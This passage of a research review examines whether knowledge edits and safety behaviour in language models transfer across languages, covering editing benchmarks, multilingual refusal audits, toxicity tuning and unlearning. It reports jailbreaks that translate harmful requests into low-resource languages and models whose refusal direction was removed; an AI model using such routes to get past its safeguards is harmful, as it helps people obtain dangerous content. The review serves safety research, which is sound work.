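Wang and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, but the KN row is a reasonable substitute. KN is meant to find and change the few weights that hold a fact. Here it got none of the edit questions exactly right and left more than 90% of unrelated answers unchanged. So a model that has learned nothing from the edit can still score about 20 points of F1 in Chinese through partial credit.

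Subtracting that floor gives MEMIT a gain of 12 points in Chinese, close to its exact-match score of 11.1%. In English the gain is 73 points by either measure. Roughly a sixth of the edit's effect therefore carried over to Chinese. On the other three models, MEMIT's exact-match scores were lower in Chinese, at 2.5% to 6.8%, and ranged from 50% to 82% in English.

The IKE row rules out one simple explanation. With the English fact in its prompt, Baichuan2-7B answered 95.9% of the Chinese questions exactly right. It must have understood the questions and been able to produce the answers in Chinese. The weight edits failed for some other reason. (IKE has its own costs. On Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, it left only 6.8% of unrelated Chinese answers exactly unchanged.)

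Edits made in Chinese transferred no better to English. After MEMIT edits in Chinese, Baichuan2-7B gave the exact answer to 88.5% of reworded Chinese questions and 1.4% of reworded English ones. On two of the other models, however, edits transferred slightly better from Chinese to English than the reverse, so neither language was consistently better as the source.

The Bi-ZsRE reliability scores for Chinese edits are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 35.3 on the edit question itself, but 93.5 on its Chinese rewording. They attribute the low reliability to the models' weaker Chinese, which can't be right if the same models do so well on Chinese rewordings. More likely, the evaluation asked the edit question in English. If so, the exact-match reliability score of 19.0% measures transfer to a direct translation of the edit question, which would be much better than transfer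 to an English rewording.

Several benchmarks followed. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) covered eight languages and used two designs: "each language for itself", where the edit and the question are in the same language, and "each language for others", where they are in different ones. The first design is a useful control, because a low score in Hindi after an English edit is weak evidence of poor transfer if Hindi edits don't work in Hindi either. CroLin-MQuAKE (2024) used two-step questions, which are a poor test of language transfer when the editor fails them in the source language too. In Bi-ZsRE, MEMIT correctly answered fewer than 2% of the questions that required reasoning from the edited fact, even when both the edit and the questions were in English. MLaKE, which Wei and colleagues presented in January 2025, found that edits transfer better within a language family than between families.

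### Facts written first in Chinese

A benchmark translated from English can contain stiff Chinese and many people and places that Chinese speakers rarely discuss. If a model knows little about these subjects in Chinese, poor transfer may result partly from the dataset. Hu and colleagues therefore started from Chinese. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate roughly 1,100 facts in 24 domains, with English versions, then removed duplicates and corrected errors by hand, leaving 1,010. The largest domain is Chinese literature, with a tenth of the items.

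This reverses the direction of translation but doesn't remove it. A language model still produced both versions, and any awkward wording may now be in the English version. Some items, such as the one about medieval Europe, also have no particular connection to China.

Hu and colleagues made 1,000 edits at once in Chinese, in English, or in both languages together. The results for Llama3-8B, in per cent, were:

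| Editor | Language of the edits | Chinese, edit prompt | Chinese, reworded | English, edit prompt | English, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2 | 56.7 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4 | 44.9 | 75.5 | 39.1 |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 38.9 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8 | 41.5 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| PMET | English | 43.2 | 43.1 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| PMET | Both | 43.2 | 42.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

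The MEMIT rows alone suggest that transfer is partial and uneven. English edits seem to take effect in Chinese 44% of the time, and Chinese edits in English only 20% of the time. When a fact is edited in both languages, the score in each is about the same as when the fact is edited only in that language.

Hu and colleagues conclude that edits in Chinese and English work independently. In one demonstration, they edited the same fact to have a different new answer in each language, and the model then answered differently in Chinese and English. They also found that the weight changes for the two languages were nearly perpendicular.

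### What an unedited model would score

PMET, another locate-then-edit method, seems to have had little effect on Llama3-8B. A working edit should at least raise the score in its own language, but PMET's scores are about 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 19.5% in English, whichever language Hu and colleagues edited in. These scores are probably close to what the model would get with no edit, so the MEMIT figures should be read against them.

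Hu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models, so the floor has to be estimated. Using PMET for this gives approximate gains for MEMIT, in percentage points:

| Language of the edits | Gain in Chinese | Gain in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 20 | 0 |
| English | 1 | 56 |

The 44.4% score for transfer to Chinese is only about one point above the floor. Real transfer may be near zero in both directions.

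The scoring explains the 43% floor for deliberately false answers. Hu and colleagues compare the model's predicted tokens with those of the expected answer, so a wrong answer gets credit for any tokens that match. In their smallest test, they edited a single fact in Chinese and report a score of 33.3% on the English prompt, which makes sense for one fact only if the score counts tokens. Teacher forcing, if the evaluation used it, would raise the floor further, particularly in Chinese, where a single character can take up more than one token.

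PMET is an imperfect stand-in for an unedited model, because its locality score in Chinese was only 70% after Chinese edits, which means the edits did change the model. But other results also suggest that an unedited model would get about the same cross-language scores. When Hu and colleagues moved MEMIT's edits to different layers of Llama3-8B, the scores stayed at 19.6% and 44.3%. On a version of Llama2-7B with extra Chinese training, PMET scored between 29.5% and 30.2% in English, and MEMIT's Chinese edits scored 30.3%. The cross-language score seems to depend on the model and the test questions, and hardly at all on the edit. Running the benchmark once on each unedited model would show whether this is right.

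The floor also distorts the transfer score in *CLM-Bench*. The published values equal the lower of the two languages' reliability scores divided by the higher. MEMIT's English edits get 58.9% (44.4 divided by 75.5), although almost all of the 44.4 is probably floor. An editor that fails equally in both languages also gets a high transfer score. AlphaEdit's Chinese edits to Qwen2-7B scored 16.9% in Chinese and 17.0% in English, for a transfer score of 99.4%.

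With baseline scores subtracted, English edits with MEMIT raised Llama3-8B's score by 56 points on the English edit prompt, about 20 points on English rewordings, and one or two points on Chinese questions. The edits therefore lost much of their effect when the prompt was reworded and nearly all of it when the prompt was translated.

Editing in both languages worked for MEMIT on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, but not on Mistral-7B. After 1,000 Chinese edits, Mistral-7B scored 7.0% on the Chinese edit prompts, compared with 33.9% on the same prompts after English edits. Adding the English edits brought the English score to 55.4% but left the Chinese score at 6.7%. The Chinese edits had damaged the model's Chinese. Its locality score was 12% in Chinese and 86% in English, so most of the damage was limited to the language of the edits.

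An English edit can also cause side effects in another language even when the new fact does not transfer. After English edits to Mistral-7B, locality was 74% in English but 55% in Chinese. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B on English facts. The model almost never gave the new answer exactly in either language, yet its answers changed on over half of the unrelated Chinese questions and 30% of the unrelated English ones. Any disturbance may simply be more likely to change the model's Chinese answers than its English ones. Someone using the model in Chinese could then get the side effects of an English correction without the corrected fact.

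### From English to German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese

Chinese and English differ in script, vocabulary and grammar, so tests on this pair cannot show which difference matters. Verma and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in five languages. They measured efficacy by CounterFact's looser rule. The results, in per cent, were:

| Editor and dataset | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
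|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| ROME, ZsRE | 76.1 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 51.3 |

Oddly, MEMIT hardly works in this table even in English, and ROME scores higher in German than in English, the language of the edit. Ye and colleagues got over 99% from both editors on paraphrases, using the same model and scoring rule. The edits in this experiment used different settings, and MEMIT made 50 at a time, but the gap is too large to ignore. The MEMIT row is very weak evidence about transfer because hardly any of its edits succeeded in the first place. The AlphaEdit row is more useful because its edits clearly worked in English.

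The German scores for ROME probably have to do with where the model starts. Efficacy records only whether the new answer has overtaken the old one. If the model is sure of the old answer in English and less sure in German, a smaller push is enough in German. A second measure that Verma and colleagues report makes this visible. Let o\* be the new answer and o the original one. The margin shift is

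Δ = log [P_after(o\*) / P_after(o)] − log [P_before(o\*) / P_before(o)]

A shift of zero means the edit left the model's relative preference unchanged. On ZsRE, ROME's average shift was 0.94 in English and 0.37 in German, yet efficacy was higher in German.

The starting point matters even more in Hindi. A model that doesn't know a fact in Hindi may rank two wrong or half-known answers almost at random, and so prefer the "new" one about half the time. When Verma and colleagues applied MEMIT to layers 24 to 28, the average Hindi margin barely moved (−0.02), but efficacy was 57.5%. AlphaEdit's Hindi score of 58.7% is practically the same. In Chinese, AlphaEdit scored 64.8% at layers where its average shift was only 0.02, which is higher than the 57.9% in the table. These are rough estimates of the score to expect without transfer, since shifts in opposite directions can average out to near zero,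 but they show that scores in the fifties are not evidence of transfer.

The margin shift already accounts for the floor, because it compares each answer with the same model before the edit. For the AlphaEdit edits in the table, the average shifts were 7.86 in English, 4.63 in German, 0.29 in Hindi, 0.18 in Urdu and 0.16 in Chinese. In a typical case, the edit multiplied the odds of the new answer against the old one by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but by only 1.3 in Hindi and 1.2 in Urdu and Chinese. These figures probably overstate how well edits transfer, because Verma and colleagues chose the layers for AlphaEdit partly by how well English edits did in the other four languages.

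Perhaps Hindi and Chinese answers are just hard to move. Verma and colleagues also edited in each language directly, which gives the same control as "each language for itself". The table shows average margin shifts for ROME in two settings where its English edits had a clear effect:

| Model and dataset | Language of the edit | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
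| Llama-3.1-8B, ZsRE | English | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ZsRE | Same as the question | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CounterFact | English | 2.58 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CounterFact | Same as the question | 2.58 | 2.78 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Llama-3.1-8B was as easy to edit in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese as in English, but English edits had almost no effect on its answers in those languages. On Gemma-3-4B, direct edits in Hindi and Urdu were weaker, so the low transfer to those two languages is partly due to the target language. Even compared with direct edits in the same language, English edits had only about a third of the effect in Hindi and much less in Urdu and Chinese.

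AlphaEdit on Gemma-3-4B is an exception. English edits from CounterFact produced large margin shifts in every language, from 13.8 in English to 8.6 in Hindi and 6.1 in Chinese. The margins alone can't show whether the fact transferred or the edits disturbed the model as a whole and made it favour the new answers indiscriminately, as plain fine-tuning did in the rewording tests. Disturbance is a plausible explanation because some edits in the same setting had less effect in their own language than in another, which should not happen if an edit carries a fact between languages. Urdu edits shifted the English margin by 12.8 and the Urdu margin by only 1.9, and Chinese edits had twice as much effect in Hindi as in Chinese.

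### How much of the gap is an artefact

Faulty translation is the most obvious possible cause of these failures. If the Chinese question is wrong or unclear, the model can answer incorrectly even when the edit has transferred. BabelEdits (2025) addresses this problem and the related problem of aliases. A person or place often has several accepted names in a language, and a foreign name can have several spellings in another script. An edited model may give a correct name and still be marked wrong because the answer key lists a different one.

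Bad translations and missing aliases lower scores in the target language, but they are too small a problem to explain the gap in Bi-ZsRE. The translators changed only 6% of the test items. On Baichuan2-7B, IKE scored 95.9% and MEMIT 11.1% with the same Chinese questions and answer key. Both problems should have lowered IKE's score too, although its demonstrations may have helped the model give answers in the expected form. Translation from English is also unlikely to be the main cause, since transfer in *CLM-Bench* was just as poor with facts written first in Chinese.

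Aliases could matter more in the comparison between English and direct edits. A Hindi edit trains the model towards the exact Hindi spelling that the test then scores. An English edit might make another spelling more likely, which the margin shift would not measure. This probably makes the direct edits look somewhat better than they should, but a shift close to zero in three languages is hard to explain by spelling.

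Giving partial credit for matching tokens makes transfer look better than it is. Correcting for this widens the gap between the edited language and the others, as the PMET comparison shows. The looser probability rule also overstates transfer in languages where the model did not strongly favour any answer before the edit.

These results come only from models that are small by current standards. Bi-ZsRE and *CLM-Bench* used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Verma and colleagues used one with 4 billion and one with 8 billion. Larger models may share more between languages. The evidence on weight edits is also limited mostly to locate-then-edit methods.

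Within these limits, and after every correction, edits that still work to a fair degree on rewordings have little or no effect in a distant language, both from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. English edits often have a substantial effect in German, however. Verma and colleagues relate this difference to typological distance, which is how much languages differ in structure, such as word order. That fits MLaKE's finding about language families, but German also shares an alphabet and many names with English, which might explain the difference too.

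Hindi and Urdu help to separate the two explanations because they have nearly the same grammar and share much everyday vocabulary, but use different scripts. Edits transfer poorly between them, whereas they should transfer easily if structural distance were what mattered. With ROME on CounterFact, a Hindi edit to Llama-3.1-8B shifted the margin by 0.73 in Hindi and 0.07 in Urdu, and an Urdu edit shifted it by 1.12 in Urdu and 0.08 in Hindi. German edits, by contrast, shifted the margin by 1.30 in German and 0.88 in English. Verma and colleagues also cite Ifergan and colleagues, who found stronger transfer between languages that share a script.

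This favours the surface-bound hypothesis, at least for edits made by these methods. The cause could be script, but it could also be the amount of training text. English and German have far more than Hindi or Urdu, and a model may form shared representations only for languages that are common in its training data. A cleaner test would write the subject's name in Latin letters within a Hindi question. If the English edit then took effect, the barrier would be the script of the name rather than the language of the question.

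## Safety audits: how often models refuse harmful requests in different languages

Refusals could in principle transfer across languages more easily than edited facts, because a refusal doesn't depend on a particular name or answer that might be spelled differently in another script. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers send a finished model harmful requests in several languages and count how often it refuses.

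Audits measure transfer less directly than editing tests do. Someone who edits a fact in English knows that the edit contained no Hindi, but outside auditors rarely know which languages a developer used in refusal training, or how often the model refused before that training. If a model refuses reliably in Hindi, its English training may have carried over, or the developer may have trained it on Hindi refusals as well. A low refusal rate in Hindi is more informative when the rate in English is high, because it suggests that the English behaviour did not fully carry over.

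### From GPT-4 to the studies of 2026

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered 1% of harmful requests in English. It answered 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages, though no more than 53% in any single one, and 11% in at least one of four high-resource languages.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 50 later studies, selected from about 1,500 search results. These studies also found that safety training worked less well in languages with less training text. Lemofouet and colleagues found that most test sets are translations from English, which tend to miss locally specific harms, and that few cover African languages. Several of the most striking rates in the review come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced.

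The review covers two benchmarks by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri for the languages of India and its neighbours. IndicJR tests 12 languages and shows that safety falls steadily as the amount of training text falls. One set of activation experiments showed a similar pattern, with refusal rates of 87.9% for high-resource languages, 78.9% for medium-resource languages and 43.9% for low-resource languages. IndicSafe adds harms specific to South Asian cultures. Hindi has far more training text than most of the languages in these studies, so good results in Hindi should not be taken to represent the whole group.

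### Ten African languages

The most recent comparison, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A language model wrote realistic scenarios for particular countries, then two harmless and two harmful English requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked and corrected machine translations of the requests. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded 2,500 examples per tested model.

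The safety score is broader than a refusal rate. It measures how appropriately a model handled the risk in a request, and a separate score measures the quality of the language in its reply. Some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
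| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as Luna and may have graded it generously, but the difference between the two commercial models and the small open ones is too large to attribute to the judge.

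Much of the safety gap in the small models probably comes from their general weakness in the African languages. Llama 3.1 8B has the widest safety gap and also the lowest score in the table for language quality in the African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which is adapted to African languages, scores 15 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B on safety in those languages, although it scores 8 points lower in English. But safety does not always fall as far as language quality. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 24 points for language quality in the African languages and only 5 for safety.

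### What developers report

Developers' figures mostly concern languages with plenty of training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), 94.67% of replies to harmful requests did not help with the harm. In Anthropic's chat application, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. The model refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them in the chat application.

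Anthropic pools the results for the seven languages, so the average could hide a low rate in one of them. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, an overall rate of 94.67% would be possible with six languages at 100% and one at only 63%. At 99.53%, no language could be below about 97%. The rates in the chat application can therefore differ only slightly between these languages, provided each had a roughly equal share of the requests. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between the same seven languages.

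This covers more languages than Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, which gives results for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only. But none of the seven languages is low-resource, and outside audits found the largest gaps in low-resource languages. For frontier models, the gap appears nearly closed in widely used languages. In African languages it is small for at least one commercial model, but that evidence comes from a single study with an automated judge.

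### What can distort a refusal rate

A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, so the model's reply doesn't test its refusal training. It can also lose the word that made the danger obvious, making the request harder to recognise as harmful. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that plain translation had become mostly ineffective against several commercial models. They attribute part of the low rates of harmful answers to poor machine translation, but the rates also rose in English, where no translation was needed, when human testers replaced an automated test. Having native speakers check the translations, as in AfriGuard, reduces translation errors.

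Most audits produce too many replies for people to read, so a classifier or another language model judges which ones are refusals, and this judge may also be weak in the language. Azime and colleagues tested an existing multilingual refusal detector that had no training in African languages and could read only short texts. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms, was below 70. A detector that they trained with African-language data and that could read longer texts scored over 90. Some of the language models they tried as judges were blocked by their own safeguards from grading harmful material. Translating the replies into English before grading can help, but any translation errors then affect the score.

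Garbled answers are a particular problem because they can look safe. A model that replies to a harmful request in Twi by repeating the question or writing nonsense has given no help, but it hasn't refused either. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance, and they found it often in the African languages. A safety score based on the share of replies that don't help with the harm, such as Anthropic's, would count a garbled reply as a success, but a strict refusal rate would count it as a failure.

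A model can give fewer harmful answers in one language than in another while also refusing less often. In tests by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 29% of requests in Hmong and 53% in Zulu, but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, compared with 17% of the Zulu ones. The other two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. A later model with better Hmong could give more harmful answers even if what it had learned about refusing stayed the same.

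A model may also follow all kinds of instructions less reliably in a language it handles poorly. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues that found this decline alongside the decline in safety. A low refusal rate can therefore be a symptom of a broader failure rather than a specific weakness in the refusal training. A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything in Hausa would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Auditors therefore need to send harmless requests in the same language and count how many the model refuses. AfriGuard's paired requests allow this check because each pair keeps the scenario the same and changes only the intent.

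Lemofouet and colleagues report that models in the IndicJR tests refused more often when the prompt demanded an answer in a fixed format, but the extra refusals did not prevent harmful answers. A reply can contain a refusal and still give the requested help. Anthropic describes a milder case in which Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but then gave related practical details.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests have also complied with some that were simply reworded in English, so when a model complies in another language, the language may not be the only cause.

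### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model gives a harmful answer in Twi, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it but not refused. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* by examining the internal states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that models should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote each one with local references and phrasing while keeping the harmful intent. If a model responds to the literal version but not to the local one, the cultural wording is a likely cause. If it responds to neither, the problem probably has another cause.

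Oppong and colleagues recorded the model's state at the last token of each request. As in activation steering, they took the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless English requests, which they call the English refusal direction, r_en. They did the same within each African language to get r_t, and calculated

retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the target language shift the model's state as far along the English direction as harmful English requests do. Zero means no shift along it, and a negative value means a shift the other way. At layer 16, the shares for the literal translations, in per cent, were:

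| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama is above 10%. Results for the localised requests were within about three points of those for the literal ones, so cultural phrasing can't be the main reason for the low values in these models. In Amharic, part of the problem may be unrelated to safety, because the models split the script into many small pieces and often produced corrupted text.

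Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write one of a list of standard refusal phrases. They did not count refusals across the dataset because they considered automated judges too unreliable in these languages. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list or in another language, and Qwen2.5 often switched languages. They also report no matching probability for English requests, so it is unclear how low 1% is by this measure.

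The two measures also don't agree very well. Hausa had retained shares near zero in all three models in the table, but it had the highest average probability of a refusal phrase, at 3.6% for literal requests. For Swahili, that probability was only 0.2%. However, native speakers who read the models' replies found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages, which is consistent with Llama's high retained share for Swahili.

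Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to the mechanism for refusing. Part of their evidence is that the literal and localised requests shifted the models' states in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means an identical direction). But they calculated both shifts by subtracting the same average for harmless requests. If the harmful and harmless requests differed in topic or length, both shifts would include that difference, whether or not the models represented harm.

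They also describe a reply in which Mistral followed a harmful request in fluent Swahili. The model had to interpret the request correctly to do this, so a general lack of Swahili can't explain the failure. It could still have failed to detect that the request was harmful. The English refusal direction can't show whether this happened, because harmful and harmless English requests can differ inside the model both in whether it detects harm and in whether it is about to refuse. A low retained share could mean that either signal is missing.

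Asking a model directly whether a request is safe comes closer to testing whether it recognises harm. When Azime and colleagues did this, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B had an average F1 of 90.6%, yet its safety score for replies in African languages was 55.1. The two scores are on different scales, and poor writing also lowers the second, but the contrast suggests that the model often could have identified the harm. However, it may not judge whether a request is safe unless it is asked to.

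A model may answer a harmful request in Twi because it fails to detect the harm, which means its representation of harm is tied to certain languages. Or it may detect the harm and answer anyway, in which case that representation may be shared across languages while the learned refusal is not. An audit that records only replies can't distinguish between these explanations, even with perfect translations and judges.

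## Training experiments: a correction taught in one language and tested in others

Researchers who train a model themselves, unlike outside auditors, know which languages the training data covered and can measure the model's behaviour before and after training.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

The most encouraging result concerns toxic writing. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on English data only. Each of the 24,576 examples paired a prompt with a toxic continuation to avoid and a harmless one to prefer. For the test, they used prompts likely to draw out toxic text in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

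| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

Even one toxic continuation in 25 counts against the model, so 3.9% is very low. The four larger models improved less, which Li and colleagues attribute to the training method, since they updated every weight in the two small models but less than 2% of the trainable parameters in the others.

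A model could also become less toxic just by writing worse. After training, mGPT's text was somewhat less natural: its perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another language model) rose from 18.7 to 23.7. But the larger BLOOM model kept its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, so general damage is unlikely to explain much of the drop in toxicity, at least in that model.

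The task is easy to pass, however, because the model doesn't have to produce a particular answer. Any harmless continuation counts, even one that ignores the prompt. In one example, mGPT continued a violent threat in Spanish with what reads like a line from a news report.

### Neurons that several languages share

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in mGPT's MLP layers. They used Geva and colleagues' key-value description, in which each neuron has a key that matches the input and a value that it adds to the output. They trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity, picked the 100 values closest to that direction, and kept the 36 whose neurons were active after toxic English prompts.

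Many of these neurons had keys and values that worked across several languages. One value raises the probability of words for women and girls in English, Spanish, German, French, Russian and other languages. The keys responded to toxic prompts in many languages, although Li and colleagues had selected the neurons using English prompts. After the English training, the neurons were less active in every language. To check that the neurons cause toxic writing, Li and colleagues also lowered the neurons' activity directly, without training. Changing 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

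This is good evidence that one small model has a shared representation of toxic language. The search started from English, so it would miss a neuron that produces toxic text only in Korean. But such neurons can't matter very much on average, because turning down the shared ones removed about four-fifths of the toxicity.

The English training reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others, and bilingual sentence retrieval predicted the differences fairly well (r = 0.73). This test takes the model's internal state for, say, a Hindi sentence and checks whether the closest English state belongs to its translation. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where it did so more often. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions, and they are also the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Most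 of the languages closest to English have plenty of training text, so the correlation can't show whether similarity to English or the amount of text matters more.

### English refusal training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with refusals and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed the models' refusal direction. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests that a language model wrote in 12 European languages, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They trained on 2,889 of these examples per language and tested on 1,400 other requests per language from the same 14 categories of harm.

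The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer in eight of the languages, in per cent:

| Language of the request | Refusal removed | Trained in English | Trained in six larger languages | Trained in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| German | 49.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Polish | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 70.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
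| Slovak | 72.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 50.4 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 57.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Training in English almost eliminated harmful answers in English but left about 20% of answers harmful in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages cut the harmful share to 1.5% or less in every language. This took 12 times as many examples, which probably accounts for part of the benefit. But training in the six larger languages used six times as many examples as English alone and still left 11% of Slovenian answers harmful, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

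Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages, which is clearly right for Slovenian speakers. But the same figures suggest that the training transferred rather well. Averaged over all 12 languages, harmful answers fell from 68% to 5%, a reduction of about 92%. In Li and colleagues' study, toxic continuations from mGPT also fell by about 92%, from 46.8% to 3.9%. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest, because Li and colleagues emphasised the size of the reduction while Krasnodębska and colleagues emphasised the harmful answers that remained.

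The starting models may have made transfer easier. The original Llama models refused most of these requests in all 12 languages, and deleting one direction may leave much of the mechanism for refusing in place. English training might then restore a behaviour the model had already learned in Slovenian. A model that had never learned to refuse in Slovenian might gain less from the same training.

### Refusing in the wrong language

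The 8-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the conclusion. After English training, it gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests on average, compared with 3.5% after training in all 12 languages. But it often stopped replying in the user's language, answering only 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak and 41% of Czech requests in Czech, down from 74% and 82% before training. The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always used the right language.

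If most of the other replies were in English, which seems likely, the small model could detect a harmful request in Slovak and refuse it, but had learned the refusal mainly as English text. The side effect also appeared after training in all 12 languages, when the same model answered French requests in French only 22% of the time, down from 98%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found an extreme version of this in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model. It gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any language, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence. The model would score well in Latvian on an audit that counts refusals, although a Latvian speaker might not be able to read its reply.

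They also trained the small model in each language separately. After Latvian training, it still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests and 8.1% of Latvian ones. After English training, it gave harmful answers to only 6.2% of Latvian requests, slightly fewer than after Latvian training. The training data could be part of the reason. In a manual check, only 63% of the Latvian answers that the model was supposed to avoid were dangerous, compared with 93% of the English ones. But the French figure was also 63%, and French was one of the best languages to train in, so the model's command of the training language probably matters more.

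Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested the English-trained small model on the toxic prompts Li and colleagues had used, which partly checks the earlier result. Its rate of harmful output across the 12 languages fell from 18.1% to 1.0%, compared with 2.2% after training in all 12. These models had learned to refuse requests, not to write harmless continuations, so the benefit of English training for toxic text doesn't depend on one kind of training data.

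### Facts taught in one language and removed in another

Unlearning experiments give researchers even more control. Most use TOFU, a dataset of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model contains no facts about these people until researchers add them through training, so researchers can choose both the language they teach each fact in and the language they try to remove it in.

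In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about a set of authors in one of five languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish). They then used DPO in one of the five languages to make the model prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer for two of these authors, and asked about those two in all five languages. They scored the replies out of 100 using an automatic check of whether each reply meant the same as the true answer.

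Learning hardly transferred across languages. Before any unlearning, facts taught in English scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. This limits how much later tests can show. English unlearning lowered the Chinese score by just 4 points, but that score was only 14 to begin with.

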